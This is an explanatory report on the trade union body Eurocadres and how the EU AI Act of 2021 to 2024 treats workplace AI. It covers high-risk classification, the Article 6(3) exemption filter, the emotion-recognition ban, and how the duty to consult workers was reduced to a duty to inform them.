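# Eurocadres and the Rules on Workers in the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

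## What is Eurocadres, and why did the AI Act matter to it?

Eurocadres (the Council of European Professional and Managerial Staff) is a Brussels-based organisation of trade unions. In EU politics, it represents workers such as engineers, data scientists, department heads and senior officials through its member unions. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. The Act treats AI systems mainly as products and sets the strictest requirements for those it classifies as high-risk, including certain systems used to hire and manage workers. In the last months of the negotiations, Eurocadres argued that these rules protected workers too little.

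### Who Eurocadres speaks for

Eurocadres dates its founding to 24 February 1993 in Luxembourg. The Maastricht treaty had just given unions and employers' organisations a formal role in EU social policy, and unions of professionals and managers wanted a voice there. In Eurocadres' *Happy Birthday!* (2018), Martin Jefflén, then its president, argued that highly educated staff sometimes have interests of their own, which the European unions might never address without a body dedicated to them. One of his examples was whistleblowing, where protection benefits all workers but managers and professionals are the most likely to come across wrongdoing.

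Eurocadres claims to represent more than six million professionals and managers, a figure that has risen over the years. An older note by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, reports a claim of over five million, and Eurocadres' *Social Partner Consultation on the Update for the Skills Agenda for Europe* (2020) gives "nearly six million". Eurocadres represents the professional and managerial staff inside unions that belong to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the main union body at EU level, so most of the six million should already be included in the 45 million members that Eurofound gives for the ETUC.

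Eurocadres works under the ETUC's auspices, but it adopts its own resolutions at a yearly General Assembly of its member organisations. An ETUC demand is therefore not automatically a Eurocadres demand, even where the two organisations probably agree.

Eurocadres also has legal standing. Eurofound lists three cross-industry confederations of employees that may take part in the EU's social dialogue: the ETUC, Eurocadres and CEC European Managers, a separate organisation with around one million managers. Each is a "social partner", an organisation of workers or employers that the Commission must consult on social policy under Article 154 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012). According to the European Commission's *Social dialogue*, the Commission consults the partners twice, first on the direction of a possible initiative and then on its content. The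 partners can pause the process for nine months to negotiate an agreement themselves. If they reach one, they either carry it out through their own members or ask for an EU directive that makes it binding.

Social partners can ask the Commission to legislate, but it can refuse. In 2015 unions and employers in central government agreed on rights to information and consultation for public employees, but the Commission refused to pass the agreement to the Council. Eurocadres complained in its *Policy programme* (2021) that this refusal jeopardises the social partners' role in making law. In the case that followed, the Court of Justice ruled that social partners cannot force the Commission to legislate, according to L&E Global, a network of employment law firms.

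### Both sides of the software

Managers represent the employer but are also employees with their own interests, which sometimes puts them, in the programme's words, "at the heart of conflicting interests". AI intensifies this conflict. In *Shaping digitalisation and ensuring employees’ rights*, a guide Eurocadres published in September 2022, Helmerich describes companies whose software measures performance, calculates who should be promoted and lets managers monitor their staff directly.

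A head of department in such a company may help choose the system, and she has to run it, explain its scores to her team and answer for a promotion that goes wrong. The same software, or another module of it, also scores her. Eurocadres also represents some of the engineers and data scientists who build these systems.

It is only fair to hold people responsible for an AI system if they can overrule it. The guide's checklist for assessing AI at work covers whether humans can reverse and override the system's decisions, and the programme lists "overconfidence" in AI and a weakening of human responsibility among the risks. Labour lawyers soon noticed a related gap in the Commission's proposal. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, an earlier draft had said that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide against using it "without any reason to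 fear negative consequences". The published proposal kept the power to disregard the system but dropped that wording. A manager whose own superior bought the software would find it hard to use the power without this protection. The article adds that even the earlier draft did not explicitly require training and powers for the managers and supervisors concerned.

In *AI Act being blunted?*, its statement on the final negotiations, Eurocadres argues more ambitiously that professionals and managers are often the people who best understand how AI systems work in practice, and that they need robust legislation to do their jobs properly. The argument that they need legislation is persuasive, but Eurocadres offers no evidence for the claim about their understanding. Helmerich's guide gives some reason to doubt it, since it has managers ask themselves whether they even know which digital systems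 their organisation uses. Many managers presumably receive scoring tools from above with little training, much as their staff do, and that is, if anything, a better reason for legal protection than expertise would be.

### What Eurocadres wanted before there was an Act

Eurocadres took its first known position on AI six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. On 15 October 2020 its General Assembly adopted a resolution that Eurocadres lists as "Professionals & Managers' Social Responsibility for an Ethical AI". The core demand, as quoted in Eurocadres' *General Assembly takes broad outlook in COVID-19 times* (2020), was for an authority that included trade union representatives. The authority would ensure the ethics of AI systems "in their design and their use" and deal with requests for help from any "developer or data scientist confronted with an ethical problem".

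The second task is for employees who are told to build something they think is wrong and have nobody outside the company to call. This is unusual because most union demands on AI concern the people subject to a system. The task follows directly from Jefflén's argument about whistleblowers. The 2021 programme proposed a broader right to speak up, for any managerial employee who has serious reasons to believe that carrying out instructions would endanger health, safety, working conditions or the quality of a product.

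The other strand was bargaining. In June 2020 the ETUC signed a framework agreement on digitalisation with three employers' organisations, BusinessEurope, SGI Europe and SMEunited. Eurocadres took part in the negotiations. The agreement covers four subjects:

- digital skills and job security
- connecting and disconnecting outside working hours
- AI and the principle that humans stay in control
- human dignity and surveillance

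In the guide's preface, Nayla Glaise, who had by then succeeded Jefflén as president, sums up its message by saying that employers should negotiate digital change with workers and their representatives rather than impose it. The text sets out a cycle of five stages for doing so, from joint exploration to joint monitoring and follow-up. Its weakness is that it relies on the signatories' national members to carry it out, so its effect in a given company depends on how strong the union is there.

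Eurocadres then ran a two-year, EU-funded project to help its unions use the agreement. It planned four workshops, and Helmerich's guide was the final product. The guide relies on the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for legal backing. It draws especially on the data protection impact assessment, a written check that an employer must carry out before certain uses of personal data. A diagram marks the stages at which employers should involve unions. The guide came out seventeen months after the Commission had proposed the AI Act, but it does not mention the Act. The AI chapter of the programme that the Eurocadres congress adopted in October 2021 does not mention it either, although the chapter calls for "enforceable regulation" of AI at the workplace to be at the top of the EU's digital agenda. At this stage Eurocadres seems to have expected more from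 bargaining and data protection than from the bill before the Parliament.

### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices as unacceptable, allows high-risk systems under detailed conditions, requires some transparency about limited-risk systems (a chatbot must not pass for a person), and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems, and Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes a point on employment and the management of workers.

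The Act divides these duties between the "provider" and the "deployer". The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, which the 2021 proposal called the "user", uses the system under its own authority. If a bank buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, write the documentation, and assess before sale whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For software of this kind, the provider does the assessment itself. The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs.

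The applicant and the bank's head of recruitment have neither role. The head of recruitment works with the system every day, but under the bank's authority.

The EU regulates machinery and toys this way, and the legal basis matches. The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) opens by citing Article 114 of the treaty, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market, and Article 16, on data protection. The side-by-side table in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* shows the same citation in every version of the text, so three years of negotiation did not change it. This mattered to Eurocadres because the Commission's duty to consult social partners covers proposals "in the social policy field". On a plain reading, that excludes a bill about the internal market, so the one formal privilege Eurocadres has in EU lawmaking did not apply.

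The file also went to committees that do not mainly deal with labour. *Dispatch No. 39*, a labour law note from 2021, reports that the Parliament had provisionally assigned it to the Committee on the Internal Market. By the time of the European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023), that committee shared the lead with the civil liberties committee.

### Why product rules fit employment badly

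Product checks happen mostly before sale, but much of the harm at work arises afterwards. The same scheduling program can spare a team its worst shifts or eliminate every idle minute, depending on the settings and other data the employer chooses. A provider can test the program for bias or malfunction, but not for what a particular employer will do with a correct result.

Employees mostly can't refuse a product their employer uses, whereas consumers can usually choose not to buy one they dislike. Labour law responds to that imbalance with collective rights, such as works councils and collective agreements, which have no obvious place in a law written for makers and users of products.

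Lawyers worried most about the Act's legal basis. EU labour directives normally set a minimum, and countries may go further. Internal market rules often restrict that freedom. Once the EU has set uniform requirements for a product, a country that demands more can be accused of obstructing trade. Some countries require employers to involve workers' representatives before installing any tool that could monitor performance. Social Europe's *Artificial intelligence and workers' rights* (2021) warned that Article 114 could be used to override such laws, so that the Act would set a maximum for labour protection when it should set a minimum. The fear was plausible, since a recital in the January 2024 text (European Union, 2024) still gives "uniform obligations for operators" as the means of preventing national differences from hampering the use of AI.

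A law based on Article 114 can still protect people, though. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) argues that the EU now uses the article to build a regulated market that also serves public aims, above all the protection of fundamental rights. That seems to describe the AI Act well where it deals with discrimination, which it does at some length. It fits collective rights less well, and the negotiators added a separate clause, Article 2(11), so that more protective labour rules could stand.

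### The ETUC's complaint, and where Eurocadres comes in

In its *Resolution on the European strategies on artificial intelligence and data* (2020), the ETUC had already called on the EU to class AI that affects workers' rights and working conditions as high-risk in principle. When the proposal appeared, the ETUC replied in *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence* that the draft "fails to address the workplace dimension". On 7 June 2021, Isabelle Schömann, an ETUC confederal secretary, sent members of the Parliament much the same text under the title *European Trade Union Confederation Assessment of the AI regulation* (2021).

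Taken literally, the charge is too strong. The ETUC itself acknowledges a few paragraphs later that the proposal covers recruitment, task allocation and the evaluation of workers. It objected mainly to the proposal's method, because an application that looks harmless can damage privacy or health once an employer combines it with others. It therefore wanted every AI system at the workplace classed as high-risk. It also wanted an authorised third party, rather than the provider, to assess systems for employment. It asked that workers' existing rights to information, consultation and participation become part of what an employer must do to comply, and that unions sit on the new European board for AI. Eurocadres did not sign the letter, but it later took up some of the same themes.

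The law then went through these stages:

- **February 2020:** the Commission publishes a White Paper that, as *Democracy at work through transparent and inclusive algorithmic management* (2024) recounts, sketches a future legal framework.
- **21 April 2021:** the Commission proposes the Act.
- **December 2022:** the Council agrees its position.
- **June 2023:** the Parliament adopts its own, including a duty to consult workers and their unions before AI enters the workplace, which the ETUC welcomed.
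- **July to December 2023:** Spain holds the Council's rotating presidency and negotiates for the governments in the trilogue, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a common text.
- **December 2023:** the negotiators reach a deal.
- **2024:** the Parliament adopts the Act in March and the Council in May.

Eurocadres' documented lobbying on the Act begins in the second half of 2023, with a letter to the Spanish presidency opposing two of the presidency's compromise proposals. On 16 November, its General Assembly endorsed a resolution supporting separate rules for the workplace, Eurocadres' *Legislation needed on AI at work* (2023). Eurocadres had probably been active before the letter, in private or through the ETUC, because the statement about the letter refers to continuing an existing call for such rules. But the Parliament and the Council had both fixed their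 positions by the autumn of 2023, so an organisation that joined in then was mostly defending or attacking wording that others had written.

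## Which AI systems at work count as high-risk?

Most of the Act's protections for workers apply only to high-risk systems, including the requirement that employers tell staff about a system in advance. In its statement on the final negotiations, Eurocadres complained that the Act does not treat the workplace as a high-risk environment. It said the Act covers "only parts of work life, namely recruitment, promotion and termination decisions", which leaves out the "vast majority of AI systems".

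Eurocadres describes the method in Annex III correctly but gets the list wrong. As the Oxford researcher Kelly-Lyth explains in *The AI Act and Algorithmic Management*, the annex first names eight areas, including employment, and then lists particular uses within each. A system is high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of those uses. The Commission's 2020 White Paper had seemed broader, giving AI in "situations impacting workers' rights" as an example of a high-risk application.

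The 2021 draft also listed task allocation, monitoring, and the evaluation of performance and behaviour, all of which Eurocadres left out. These uses probably affect more people on a working day than hiring and dismissal do. Later amendments do not explain the omission, because Eurocadres was describing the Commission's "original position". Eurocadres may just have been using shorthand, but the omission made the draft look weaker than it was.

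Eurocadres gives no figure for the "vast majority". The claim is very likely true if it counts every program with some AI in it, because most office software makes no decisions about staff. It is much less clear for software that manages people. In *AI at Work*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025) cite an OECD survey in which more than 70% of managers said their companies had some automated tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating staff. Point 4 of Annex III, on employment, should cover many of the tools that use AI.

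### How point 4 changed

Point 4(a) covers hiring, and point 4(b) covers managing existing workers. Wolters Kluwer quotes the draft law, and L&E Global gives the final law's wording.

| Use | 2021 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | "advertising vacancies" | "targeted job advertisements" |
| Applications | "screening or filtering applications" | "analyse and filter job applications" |
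| Terms of work | no mention | "decisions affecting terms of work-related relationships" |
| Promotion and dismissal | "promotion and termination" | "promotion or termination" |
| Tasks | "task allocation" | "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits" |
| Monitoring and evaluation | performance and behaviour | performance and behaviour |

The new wording on terms of work makes the list longer and covers pay, for instance. *Employment*, a European Commission web page of worked examples, describes a ride-hailing platform's software that cuts the pay rate of drivers with low passenger ratings. The Commission classes the software as high-risk because pay is one of the terms of the work relationship.

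The draft classed any AI that allocated tasks as high-risk. The negotiators narrowed this in the final law to AI that allocates tasks based on individuals' behaviour or personal traits. *Recital 57* justifies listing employment systems as high-risk by their "appreciable impact on future career prospects, livelihoods" and workers' rights. That reason would also apply to a program that uses no information about anyone's behaviour, if its roster cuts someone's hours by a third.

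The final wording clearly covers professionals. One of the Commission's examples is a law firm whose software scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times and how quickly they answer emails, and uses the score to assign client work. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission applies the list to freelancers and independent contractors as well as employees. It also treats monitoring that systematically evaluates workers as high-risk, even if their pay and hours stay the same.

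Employers' organisations see the same list as a reason not to change the law. *AI at work*, by the Finnish technology industry association Teknologiateollisuus, goes through these uses to argue that employers must already oversee the AI that matters.

### The broader scope other unions wanted

UNI Europa, the European federation of service workers' unions, called for a high-risk label on "any AI system that is intended for implementation at work" in its *Comments on the Commission proposal for a regulation laying down harmonized rules* (2021). The federation noted that the draft's list already covered uses such as task allocation, but it expected new kinds of software to fall outside the list. The Commission would be able to add uses to an existing area later, but UNI Europa argued that adding a system after it has caused harm is too late. It also pointed out that the Commission's criteria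 for additions include an imbalance of power, which in its view always exists between employer and worker.

Later, the same document limits the demand to systems that affect workers or working conditions. This is a much better rule because it would exclude tools such as spam filters, which are intended for use at work but hardly change anyone's working conditions.

That November, the German union confederation (DGB) made a more detailed demand in *The German Trade Union Confederation’s Position on the EU Commission’s draft* (2021). It wanted high-risk status for all AI intended for decisions on an employment relationship, from its start to its end, as well as for AI that affects employees through their personal data or in their training, and for AI in "human-machine interactions". Like UNI Europa, it wanted outsiders to assess these systems. A planned revision of EU machinery law would already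 have made AI in safety components high-risk, which the DGB called a significant step forward but too narrow.

The final law's wording on terms of work is fairly close to the DGB's demand on decisions, but the law has no equivalent for human-machine interaction in general. Point 4 covers AI that helps to decide about workers and mostly leaves out AI that people work with. UNI Europa mentions a Belgian bank that was considering an algorithm to "digitally assist" its staff. Such a tool may take over the interesting half of a job, or lead managers to expect twice the output, without assessing any particular employee. This may well change the work of engineers and other professionals more than AI that helps to decide about them, and here Eurocadres' complaint about "parts of work life" is most convincing.

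Even so, UNI Europa's broadest rule would have put a desk-booking program through the same procedure as software that selects people for dismissal. The provider would have had to document its data and manage its risks for very little benefit. The unions had a reason to ask for such broad coverage, since the employer's duties towards staff and the provider's technical duties both depend on the high-risk label. A law that separated these duties could have required employers to discuss a harmless-looking tool with staff without giving its provider the same technical duties as the provider of a dismissal system. Neither UNI Europa nor the DGB proposed this separation in its demand on scope.

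### How a listed system can escape

Under the 2021 draft, a system intended for a listed use was automatically high-risk. In 2023 the Parliament's committees added a filter under which a listed system would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The ETUC's *MEPs leave workers’ rights loophole in AI Act* predicted that providers would admit to risks for workers but call them non-significant, which is very hard to disprove before anyone has used the system. The committees' text included a procedure for notifying the authorities, but the ETUC thought this would only lead to "forum shopping" for the weakest supervisor. Eurocadres does not mention the filter in its statement on the negotiations.

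The final law kept a filter in Article 6(3) and spelled out when it applies. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the general test: a listed system is exempt if it does not pose "a significant risk of harm", for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. In practice the provider works through these steps:

1. It checks whether Annex III lists the system's intended use. If not, the system is not high-risk under that annex, and the provider does not need the filter.
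2. It checks whether the system profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour. A listed system that does this is always high-risk.
3. If there is no profiling, it checks whether the system meets at least one of four conditions. The system must (a) perform a narrow procedural task, (b) improve the result of work that a human has already completed, (c) detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or (d) do preparatory work for an assessment.
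4. If the provider concludes that the system is exempt, it documents its reasoning before the system goes on the market and registers the system in a public EU database.

The exclusion of profiling removes much of the ETUC's worry, because the filter cannot exempt software that scores workers. The other half of the objection stands, because the provider still judges its own product and has an obvious interest in the answer. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that if the provider decides a system is not high-risk, most of the Act's obligations do not apply to the employer either. Authorities can ask for the provider's reasoning, but the provider does not need their approval before selling the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, left this arrangement in place and simplified registration.

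There is a good case for some filter. The European Commission exempts a tool that confirms whether an applicant belongs to the bar association, and another that finds interview slots and passes on requests for a sign language interpreter. Both are used in recruitment, but neither affects who gets the job. Condition (c) covers software that searches a company's anonymised past hiring decisions for signs of bias. Workers would gain little from a rule that regulated such audits as heavily as the hiring software they check.

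One of the Commission's more doubtful exemptions covers software that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. If the software fails to recognise a foreign degree, recruiters who search for that degree won't see the candidate, even though the software hasn't ranked anyone. The Commission's page calls this a narrow procedural task but cites letter (d), the condition for preparatory work. This is probably a mistake, but it also suggests that the conditions are easy to confuse. Social Europe's *The AI Act deregulation in disguise*, written just after the political deal, warned that the filter might let some high-risk applications escape the Act, and the CV software seems a plausible example.

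These examples also appear in draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Supervisors will probably start from the guidelines anyway, but a court could classify systems differently.

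### Four tools in one firm

Suppose a chain of garden centres buys four AI tools: a CV ranker, two shift planners and a writing assistant.

A CV ranker that compares applications with the job description and gives the recruiter a top five is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III. This is true even if the recruiter is free to ignore the ranking, because the European Commission looks at whether the scores are a main input to the decision. The provider cannot rely on the exemption in Article 6(3), since scoring applicants on their skills and experience is profiling.

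One shift planner, for the sales staff, records who comes late, who turns down offered shifts and whom customers rate well, then gives the busiest Saturdays to the people with the best record. Point 4(b) covers this as allocation based on individual behaviour, and the planner also evaluates performance. The Commission gives an almost identical example, in which workers with a low rank get fewer shifts and lower variable pay. This planner is high-risk, and again the filter is not available.

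The other planner, for the warehouse, uses only opening hours and the number of people needed at each time, and fills the slots in rotation. It is most likely not high-risk under the wording of the final law, because it allocates work without looking at anyone's behaviour or traits. It would have been high-risk under the 2021 draft, which covered "task allocation" without that condition. A lawyer for the staff could still argue that a planner which fixes people's hours makes decisions on the terms of their work, and the Commission's examples do not resolve this question.

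This planner can still produce a bad roster, with a late closing shift on Thursday and an early delivery on Friday. If the firm later adds punctuality data, the planner becomes the kind of system listed in point 4(b). The DGB had warned in 2021 that employers often decide the purpose of workplace software themselves. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this problem: a firm that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. But the firm has to notice that it has changed the purpose, and a manager may not realise that ticking a box in the settings can do this.

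The writing assistant only corrects the language of promotion reports and flags wording that might be biased, after a manager has chosen the rating and written the reasons. Its use relates to promotion, so point 4(b) of Annex III applies, but the Commission exempts it under condition (b) because it improves completed human work. In the Commission's example, the company also requires the manager to check the revised text. The assistant would be high-risk if it suggested the rating. If the company used it only for product descriptions, Annex III would not apply.

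### The ban on inferring emotions

The Act bans some uses of AI at work rather than classing them as high-risk. It prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The 2021 draft had no such ban. Kelly-Lyth found that only one of the draft's four prohibited practices, harmful subliminal manipulation, might matter to employees. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound in lorry cabs that pushes drivers to stay on the road longer than is safe. UNI Europa complained at the time that software for reading emotions and detecting lies remained legal despite being highly unreliable, especially in an ethnically or culturally diverse workforce.

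Lazaro Cabrera and Maier explain that the Commission interprets the exceptions to the ban narrowly in its guidelines. An employer cannot use the medical exception to monitor general stress levels. The safety exception protects life and health but not property, so an employer cannot use it to detect theft. Job applicants have the same protection as employees. The Commission added its own exception for training, provided the results are not shared with the personnel department and cannot affect anyone's career. The ban does not cover systems that detect physical states such as pain or fatigue.

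Emotion recognition allowed under an exception to the ban is still high-risk, because Annex III lists it under biometrics. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for Annex III systems start only in December 2027.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of her emails is therefore legal under this rule, but it would count as high-risk under point 4 if her employer used it to monitor her behaviour.

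## Must employers consult workers before using AI, or only inform them?

Under the final AI Act, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, but they don't have to consult them. Other EU law sometimes requires consultation. Directive 2002/14/EC, the EU's general law on informing and consulting workers, defines information as giving representatives enough data to understand and examine a matter, and consultation as an exchange of views and a dialogue between representatives and the employer.

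An employer that only has to inform a works council can announce new software on Friday and start using it the following Monday. If the employer has to consult the council, it must first hear and discuss the council's objections, but it can still go ahead if the two sides disagree.

### How the duty to consult came and went

Neither the Commission's 2021 draft nor the position that the governments agreed in December 2022 required employers to consult or inform workers before using AI. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 24 November from the Spanish presidency to the member states' ambassadors, shows the competing versions side by side, and the Commission and Council columns are blank on this point.

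The Parliament added a duty to consult in June 2023. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, deployers would have to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement", in line with Directive 2002/14/EC. They would also have to inform the employees affected. The ETUC welcomed the change and cited an OECD report which found that workers more often report positive effects from AI where their employer has consulted them through their unions. Companies that consult their staff may well treat them better in other ways too, which weakens the evidence that consultation itself makes the difference.

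The draft agreement in the presidency's note replaces "consult" with "inform". Employers would only have to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that the system would apply to them. The presidency marked the more contested provisions red and left them for the last political trilogue on 6 December. It marked the "inform" wording green, meaning it needed only confirmation, so in practice the duty to consult was probably lost before that meeting.

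The final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is almost the same as the November draft. Under Article 26(7), employers "shall inform workers’ representatives and the affected workers" before they put a high-risk system into service or use it at the workplace. This was a retreat from the Parliament's text for the unions, but also a concession by the governments, whose own position had included no such duty.

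Article 26(7) requires the employer to tell people that they will be subject to the system, but not what it measures or how it weighs the results. The Parliament had also wanted deployers to explain a system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes to anyone affected by them, but Article 26(11) keeps only the duty to tell people that they are subject to such a system. An engineer could therefore learn that software will evaluate her work without learning whether it counts her drawings or her emails. Article 26(7) adds that the information must follow EU and national rules on informing workers "where applicable". Where Directive 2002/14/EC applies, her representatives should get enough material to examine the system properly.

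Because of that phrase, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024) calls it "not entirely clear" whether the Act creates its own duty or only refers to existing ones. Recital 92 of the Act suggests that the duty is separate, because it describes informing workers as still necessary where employers fall outside the conditions of other laws. Recitals only guide how a law is interpreted, but this one fits the plain wording of the article.

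### The letter to the Spanish presidency

Eurocadres wrote to the Spanish presidency during the trilogues, asking it to withdraw two proposed amendments. Its article *AI Act being blunted?* describes the letter, which Eurocadres does not seem to have published. According to Eurocadres, one amendment would have reduced unions' role in the adoption of AI systems from being consulted to "merely being informed". Eurocadres said that under the other, only the developers of AI systems would still have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written analysis, made before use, of how an AI system may affect people's rights.

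The article is undated, but it and the letter most likely date from October or the first half of November 2023. The news site Euractiv reported that the presidency circulated discussion papers on fundamental rights and on workplace decision-making on 13 October 2023, and these match the two amendments. On Eurocadres' website, the article's post number falls between those of a report on a Spanish conference that autumn and the resolution of 16 November, although post numbers are not proof of date.

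Eurocadres found a more sympathetic audience at the conference. Its *UE23 keeps AI in spotlight* describes a presidency event on the future of work in Santiago de Compostela, which Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, attended. Nayla Glaise moderated a debate on AI and algorithms at work, and all the panellists agreed on the need for human oversight, health and safety assessments, training and strict enforcement. But the Council handled the AI Act in its working party on telecommunications, so sympathy among labour ministers may have had little influence on the negotiations.

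Eurocadres predicted that under a duty only to inform, workers and their representatives would have "no role to play in the onboarding or vetoing of new systems". The mention of a veto is misleading, because the Parliament's text required employers to seek an agreement but not to reach one. Unions would still have lost a right to be heard, which matters a good deal when an employer has not yet signed the contract for the software.

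Eurocadres also argued that a duty to inform would add nothing, because a part of the Act based on the GDPR already provided for telling workers about new technologies that use their personal data. This is mostly convincing for individual employees, but Article 26(7) adds a small benefit by also requiring employers to inform workers' representatives, who can compare cases across the workforce and may have rights under other laws.

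### Who assesses the effects on workers' rights?

Eurocadres wanted the impact assessment to take place at the workplace, where people actually use the system. It gave two reasons:

- Companies may modify a system, or use it in ways that the developer's assessment did not consider.
- A system may change its own behaviour through machine learning.

The developer of performance software has no way of knowing who is on the teams an employer will use it to assess. The developer might test it on full-time sales teams and find nothing wrong. An employer might then use it on a team where two people work part-time and one has just come back from sick leave, and all three would score badly because the software counts sales per month.

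The point about learning supports repeated checks, wherever they take place. Even an employer's own assessment before first use won't catch something the system learns in its second year. The Parliament's text addressed this by requiring a new assessment if the original one no longer held. The final law gives deployers a more general duty to monitor a high-risk system and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

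Eurocadres's description of the amendment does not match the Council of the EU note. The note keeps the duty to carry out the assessment on deployers, rather than moving it to developers, but limits it to public bodies and private companies that provide services of general interest. Eurocadres may have been reacting to an earlier proposal or describing the practical effect loosely. For most private workplaces, that effect was close to what Eurocadres feared, because the provider's own checks would be the main risk analysis the Act required before use.

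The Spanish presidency started from the governments' position, which had no impact assessment. Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request* reports that the presidency was already asking governments in July whether they could show some flexibility. By November it had told them that some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with the Parliament. It offered them a version that was "relatively light and easy to comply with", in which deployers would check that the provider had met its obligations and focus on the remaining risks.

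The same proposal would have removed a second consultation requirement, which Eurocadres' article does not mention. Under the Parliament's version, deployers other than small and medium-sized firms had to involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible, including the social partners, and give them six weeks to respond. The presidency suggested replacing this consultation with a simple notification to the supervisory authority. Unions would thus have lost both of the ways to comment on a new system that the Parliament had given them.

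### Which employers must do the assessment

The final duty, in the European Commission's *Article 27*, applies to public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of these public services. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6*, public bodies and these private entities must assess all the high-risk systems in Annex III except those linked to critical infrastructure. The systems they must assess include those for managing staff, so a private hospital has to assess any software for scoring its nurses before using it.

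Article 27 does not require an ordinary private employer, such as a software company or a car manufacturer, to assess the tool that ranks its engineers. Social Europe's article on the December deal lists banks and insurers alongside hospitals and schools as organisations that must do the assessment. On the most natural reading of Article 27, though, a private bank has to assess the software that scores its borrowers but not the software that scores its branch managers. The senior officials whom Eurocadres represents therefore gain more from Article 27 than most of its members in private companies.

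Private employers may still have to do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and software that scores people is likely to call for one. If so, Article 26(9) of the Act requires them to use the provider's information for it. The presidency cited the overlap between this assessment and the Act's new one as a reason to keep the new one light. The GDPR also requires employers to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", a condition that makes it easy for a reluctant employer to avoid doing so. Because the assessment starts from the handling of personal data, it can easily leave out questions such as whether a target is reasonable.

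### What Directive 2002/14/EC still requires

Recital 92 states that the Act does not affect employers' existing duties to inform and consult workers on decisions to use AI, including those under Directive 2002/14/EC. Workers in many larger companies therefore do have a role, contrary to the claim that they would have none. The recital itself creates no duty to consult, so industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing unions, gave the Act too much credit when it complained that the negotiators had "relegated" consultation to a recital.

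Where the directive applies, it gives representatives a fairly strong position. According to a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU agency for safety and health at work, they can meet the employer and obtain a response. The two sides must consult "with a view to reaching an agreement" on decisions within the employer's powers, the same wording the Parliament used for AI. Governments must protect the representatives and provide for measures against employers who do not comply.

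When consultation dropped out of the Act, a works council in a large company therefore lost less than Eurocadres suggested. It mainly lost certainty about when the employer must consult it. The directive requires consultation on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation or contracts, and an employer can argue that a new dashboard changes neither. Under the Parliament's text, the high-risk label alone would have triggered consultation.

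The directive also leaves out many workplaces. Under *Article 3*, each country chooses whether to apply it to undertakings (companies) with at least 50 employees in that country or to establishments (single sites) with at least 20. According to a recital in *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), the EU wanted to avoid burdens that would hinder the creation and growth of small firms. Countries may set rules that are more favourable to employees, and some do. They may also keep special rules for organisations with, for example, religious, charitable, educational or scientific aims, if those rules already existed when the directive took effect.

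The directive also leaves out most public administration, because it covers only organisations that carry out an economic activity. The 2015 agreement for central government, which the Commission later refused to pass on to the Council, would have helped to fill this gap. A ministry that scores its officials with AI must carry out an impact assessment under Article 27, but the directive does not require it to consult them. A large private company must consult its workers but does not have to carry out the assessment.

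The directive also does little for staff who have never elected representatives, because it gives its rights to the employees' representatives that national law provides for.

The EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, has since called for stronger rules under the directive when employers introduce high-risk AI. It also asked for explicit guidance on Directive 89/391, the EU's general directive on health and safety at work, which requires employers of any size to consult workers on how new technology will affect their safety and health. Software that scores workers all day could plausibly cause enough stress to trigger this duty, but the duty covers only the effects on safety and health.

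### A firm of 40 people

For example, a private engineering consultancy with 40 employees in one office might buy software that scores each engineer's performance from timesheets and missed deadlines. This use makes the system high-risk. The staff have two elected representatives. The table shows what each version of the Act alone would require the firm to do before using the software.

| Version | Inform staff? | Consult representatives? | Assess the effect on fundamental rights? |
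|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | No | No | No |
| Council, 2022 | No | No | No |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Draft agreement, November 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| Final law | Yes | No | No |

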